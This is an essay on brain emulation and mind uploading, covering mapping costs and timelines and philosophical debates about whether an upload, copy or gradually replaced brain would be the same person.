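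Brain mapping is getting much cheaper. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 for recent work on fish larvae. At $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. A 2023 estimate for mapping a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, was at least $7 billion and up to 17 years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that newer methods could do it for $100 million, or $1.43 a neuron, in about five years. If that price held for people, a human brain would cost about $120 billion.

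A map of a brain doesn't show how its neurons behave, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody can yet reliably work this out from structure alone. Nor can any existing method record every signal from at least 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. Uploading requires what they call an emulation, which produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original brain, whereas a simulation only has to produce the right outputs.

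Some impressive demonstrations fall well short of that. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a simulated mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons. Its builders used general databases of mouse cells and connections, so the model contains no particular mouse's memories. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* describes how independent developers connected a simulation based on the fly map to the video game *Doom*, and notes that the developers chose which cells would control which commands.

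The median neuroscientist in the 2025 survey gave even odds of emulating a worm by about 2045, a mouse by about 2065 and a human by about 2125. Kurzweil's forecast for the singularity is also 2045. The respondents answered in 2024, and AI that speeds up research could make emulation possible sooner. According to the Asimov Press essay, it is plausible that readers will live to see a human emulation.

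Researchers will also need to agree on what counts as a faithful copy. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that compare an emulation's behaviour with the animal's, including how each responds to deliberate interference. For example, experimenters could silence the same neurons in a fly and in its emulation and see whether both stop walking. Uploads could fail such tests if, as Penrose thinks, human thought depends on processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

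### Two copies of one person

If a copy passed every test, whether it was the person who died would depend on what a person is. Kurzweil, Moravec and Tipler all rely on some form of patternism, the view that a human being A and a later upload B are the same person if, and only if, A's brain and B have the same pattern. Moravec called everything other than the pattern "mere jelly". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot examines patternism in *Software Immortals: Science or Faith?* (2012), a chapter in Eden and colleagues' collection.

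The main argument for patternism is that the atoms in a body come and go while the person remains. Proudfoot replies that a body can also stay the same while its atoms change, so the argument doesn't show that people can exist without their bodies. Patternists are also vague about which pattern matters. It might be the arrangement of atoms, the connections between neurons, or a set of memories and character traits, and each would require a different kind of scan.

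A more serious problem arises if A dies and technicians start two identical copies, B and C:

1. A and B have the same pattern, so A is B.
2. A and C have the same pattern, so A is C.
3. Therefore B is C.

But B might live on the internet while C controls a robot on a distant planet. If B and C are the same person and only C sees a sunrise there, that person both sees it and doesn't see it.

Technicians could avoid this situation by never running two copies, but Proudfoot objects that this is a practical answer to a logical problem. It would be strange if B, started by technicians in Tokyo, stopped being A because technicians in Paris started C an hour later. Some philosophers accept this result, holding that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. Chalmers notes that others find it unacceptable for a person's survival to depend on what happens to somebody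 else.

Moravec accepted that B and C are the same person at first, but thought they would become different people as their experiences diverged. This leads to another contradiction, because B and C are each the same person as their later selves. If B and C are one person at first, their later selves must also be one person, which Moravec denied.

### Upgrades and degrees of identity

Patternists also expect uploads to improve themselves, perhaps for thousands of years. But if a person is a pattern, changing the pattern replaces the person. Moravec thought people who kept changing "must die bit by bit" but did not find this so terrible. Proudfoot thinks the consequence is worse, because each upgrade would end one short-lived person and begin another.

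Tipler's version of patternism allows for change by requiring only that two patterns be "sufficiently close". Suppose this means sharing at least 90 per cent of their features, and that person A is upgraded to B and then to C, with each upgrade replacing a different 6 per cent. A and B share 94 per cent, as do B and C, so by Tipler's rule A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C. A must then be the same person as C, but they share only 88 per cent, so by the same rule they are different people.

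One way to avoid the contradictions is to let identity come in degrees. In fuzzy logic, a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. "A is B" might be 0.99 true after a small upgrade and almost completely false after a thousand years of upgrades. This also covers the case of two copies, since "A is B" and "A is C" could each be half true while "B is C" is false. Proudfoot agrees that this avoids the contradictions, but says patternists still have to explain what a half-true identity would be.

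The philosopher Gareth Evans argued in 1978 that identity can never be indeterminate. If it were indeterminate whether A is B, B would have the property of being indeterminately identical to A. A lacks this property, because A is definitely A. Nothing can both have and lack a property, so A and B would be different things, and it would not be indeterminate whether A is B.

A patternist could reply that the name is vague, not the person. If nobody has decided whether the name "Ray Kurzweil" covers an upload, Evans's argument fails, because the name doesn't yet pick out one thing. But survival then depends partly on how people agree to use a name. That is little comfort to someone about to have their brain scanned, who wants it to be definitely true that they will wake up after death.

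### What Kurzweil concedes

Kurzweil admits that a copy made during his lifetime might look and act just like him but would not be him, even if someone then destroyed the original. According to patternism, the copy would be him, so by his own judgement the theory is false. Yet he writes that his "personal philosophy remains based on patternism". Proudfoot compares this to Voltaire's description of faith as believing what appears to our understanding to be false.

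He could be more consistent by emphasising his remark that he is a pattern "that persists in time". If persisting requires unbroken continuity, the copy is not him, but neither would an upload made from a preserved brain be him, nor anything a machine re-created from his letters.

Kurzweil also proposes a personal version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell an upload from the original. Yet he holds that a successful upload must be conscious and that no objective test can detect consciousness, so an upload could pass his test without being a success. He says he would accept anything that seemed conscious as conscious, and calls this position philosophical rather than scientific. Proudfoot counts this as faith too, because Kurzweil believes something he admits he can't justify scientifically.

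This second charge is weaker. Nobody can observe another person's consciousness, but inferring it from their behaviour and their similarity to oneself is reasonable. An emulation would share a person's behaviour and the organisation of their brain, though not their biology, so the inference would be less secure but not baseless. Kurzweil is also open about making a philosophical judgement. Still, he can't use the test to confirm that anyone has survived.

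### Heylighen and Parfit

In a reply to Proudfoot, the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen calls this style of argument "analytic nitpicking". He says that personal identity is vague and fluid, like most concepts in everyday use, and that fine distinctions about it mean little to scientists and practitioners. He is right that no measurement of B or C would come out differently if patternism were false. But the answer matters in practice to someone deciding whether to let technicians destroy their brain for a scan.

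Heylighen considers himself the same person he was forty years ago because his body and personality have remained broadly continuous. Re-creating someone after death would break that continuity, so he agrees with Proudfoot that it would not bring them back. He adds that a disembodied upload would lack the body and environment that a mind needs. But he thinks people could achieve a kind of technological immortality if electronics gradually replaced the parts of their bodies. Gradual replacement would not help people who have already died, and it does not support Moravec's plan for backup copies.

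The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting each half of your brain into a new body, where each half could support a person with your memories. If only one operation succeeded, you would probably say that you had survived. It seems absurd that a second success should kill you. But the two people can't both be you, because they are different people. Parfit concluded that what matters is a certain psychological and causal continuity with a future person, rather than being identical to that person. You can have this continuity with two people at once.

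As Chalmers explains, the same reasoning extends to uploading. A can survive as both B and C without being identical to either, so there is no contradiction. But survival in this sense differs from Kurzweil's promise that you will live on. On Parfit's view, a future person would continue your life in the way that matters, and ordinary survival was never worth much more than that. Researchers could check whether the upload had your memories and whether they came from your brain, but not whether that ought to satisfy you, because that is a question of value.

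Moravec took this attitude to its limit. He thought that someone in danger should take comfort in having a duplicate, and that wanting to save oneself anyway was an "evolutionary hangover". Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, has suggested that posthumans might differ so much from the humans they came from that they would be other people. He thinks they would be worth creating anyway, because people can value things other than themselves. That may be a good reason to create them, but if they are other people, creating them would not make the original humans immortal.

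### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Chalmers thinks gradual replacement is the safest way to upload. Tiny devices would learn what each neuron does and take its place, one after another, until the whole brain was electronic. He considers three possible outcomes for consciousness. It could vanish when a single neuron was replaced, which seems very unlikely. It could fade slowly, but then people would lose much of their experience while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed, which he finds hard to believe. He concludes that consciousness would probably remain throughout.

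People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients with brain damage are blind and deny it, but they reveal their mistake by walking into furniture. A patient whose neurons were gradually replaced would show no such signs, because each device would do exactly what its neuron did. This makes Chalmers's conclusion that consciousness would survive plausible, but it also prevents anyone from testing it, since the patient would report that nothing had changed whether or not consciousness was fading. Chalmers expects most people to be convinced once their friends and relatives have gone through the process. He may well be right, but the friends and relatives would say the same things even if they had lost consciousness.

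His argument about identity is similar. Suppose devices replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month. He is surely still Dave after the first month, and no later month seems different enough to kill him, so he should still be Dave after 100 months. If he can survive replacement over months, it is hard to see why he could not survive it over hours, over seconds, or all at once.

A second argument leads to the opposite conclusion. If a scan leaves Dave's brain unharmed, the living man still seems to be Dave, and the upload someone else. Destroying the living man should not turn the upload into Dave. Chalmers finds both arguments suggestive, although they can't both be sound. He leans towards optimism but would hesitate before having his brain destroyed for a scan. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 per cent leaned towards the view that a person would survive a teleporter that destroyed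 their body and built an exact duplicate from new matter, and 31 per cent thought the person would die.

Chalmers describes two possible reasons for the difficulty. Survival may be a further fact, which someone could fail to know even if they knew everything physical and mental about Dave and his upload at every moment. In that case, the evidence can't settle whether Dave survived. Or there may be no such fact, only physical and psychological connections that people can value as they choose, so once those connections are known there is nothing more to find out. Chalmers does not know which view is right.

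Gradual replacement is still the best of the three replies because it preserves most of what people ordinarily mean by staying alive, but it supports a much narrower promise. The patient has to be alive when the process begins, so it cannot help a preserved brain that nobody can revive. Replacing 86 billion neurons in 100 months would mean replacing about 330 every second without a serious mistake. Once a person has become software, anyone with access could copy them, which brings back the problem of B and C.

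### Re-creating the dead from records

Most of the dead left no preserved brain. Moravec imagined superintelligent archaeologists reconstructing them from traces scattered across the solar system. Chalmers considers a more modest version, in which a superintelligence works from ordinary records, including medical scans and genetic material. He doesn't rule out that the result could be close to the original person, because general knowledge about brains would supply much of what the records lack.

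But general knowledge can't supply private details. Suppose a woman wrote a letter in 1890 while thinking about her brother, and never mentioned it. If she had been thinking about her sister instead, the letter might have been exactly the same. Proudfoot makes this objection to Moravec, arguing that the surviving clues would fit an indefinite number of different pasts and that Moravec doesn't explain how the machines would know which one happened. Greater intelligence would help the machines find every surviving trace, but they still couldn't recover details that left no trace.

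Even unusually good records contain too little information to specify a person's brain. Someone who wrote a thousand words a day for fifty years would leave about 18 million words, or roughly a billion bits of text. A human brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so even at one bit per connection, the diary would have to be 100,000 times as long to specify them all. Knowledge of what human brains have in common would reduce the shortfall, but it would not help with the memories and habits that distinguished the writer from other people.

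Companies already sell chatbots modelled on dead people's messages and recordings. A good one may sound uncannily like a dead parent to the children, but they can judge it only by what they remember, and much of that may be in the records the company used. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the limits of such imitation with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make something up. A true emulation would remember the event or report that it didn't.

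A harder test would be to ask the machine for something that only the dead person knew but others can check, such as the combination of a safe that nobody has opened since the death. A chatbot built from the person's letters should do no better than chance unless the letters contain a clue. One wrong answer would not prove much, since living people forget combinations too, but repeated failures on things the person could hardly have forgotten would show that the machine had only imitated them.

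A superintelligence might try to compensate for the missing information by creating every person who fits the records. One of these people might have the right memories, but nobody could tell which, not even the re-created people, since each would sincerely remember a different life. It is also unclear why a superintelligence would do this. Tipler expects it to feel an obligation to its human ancestors, but Proudfoot points out that it might feel no more obligation to us than we feel to millipedes. Chalmers says his own strategy is to write about uploading, in the hope that somebody will reconstruct him, "if only to prove me wrong".
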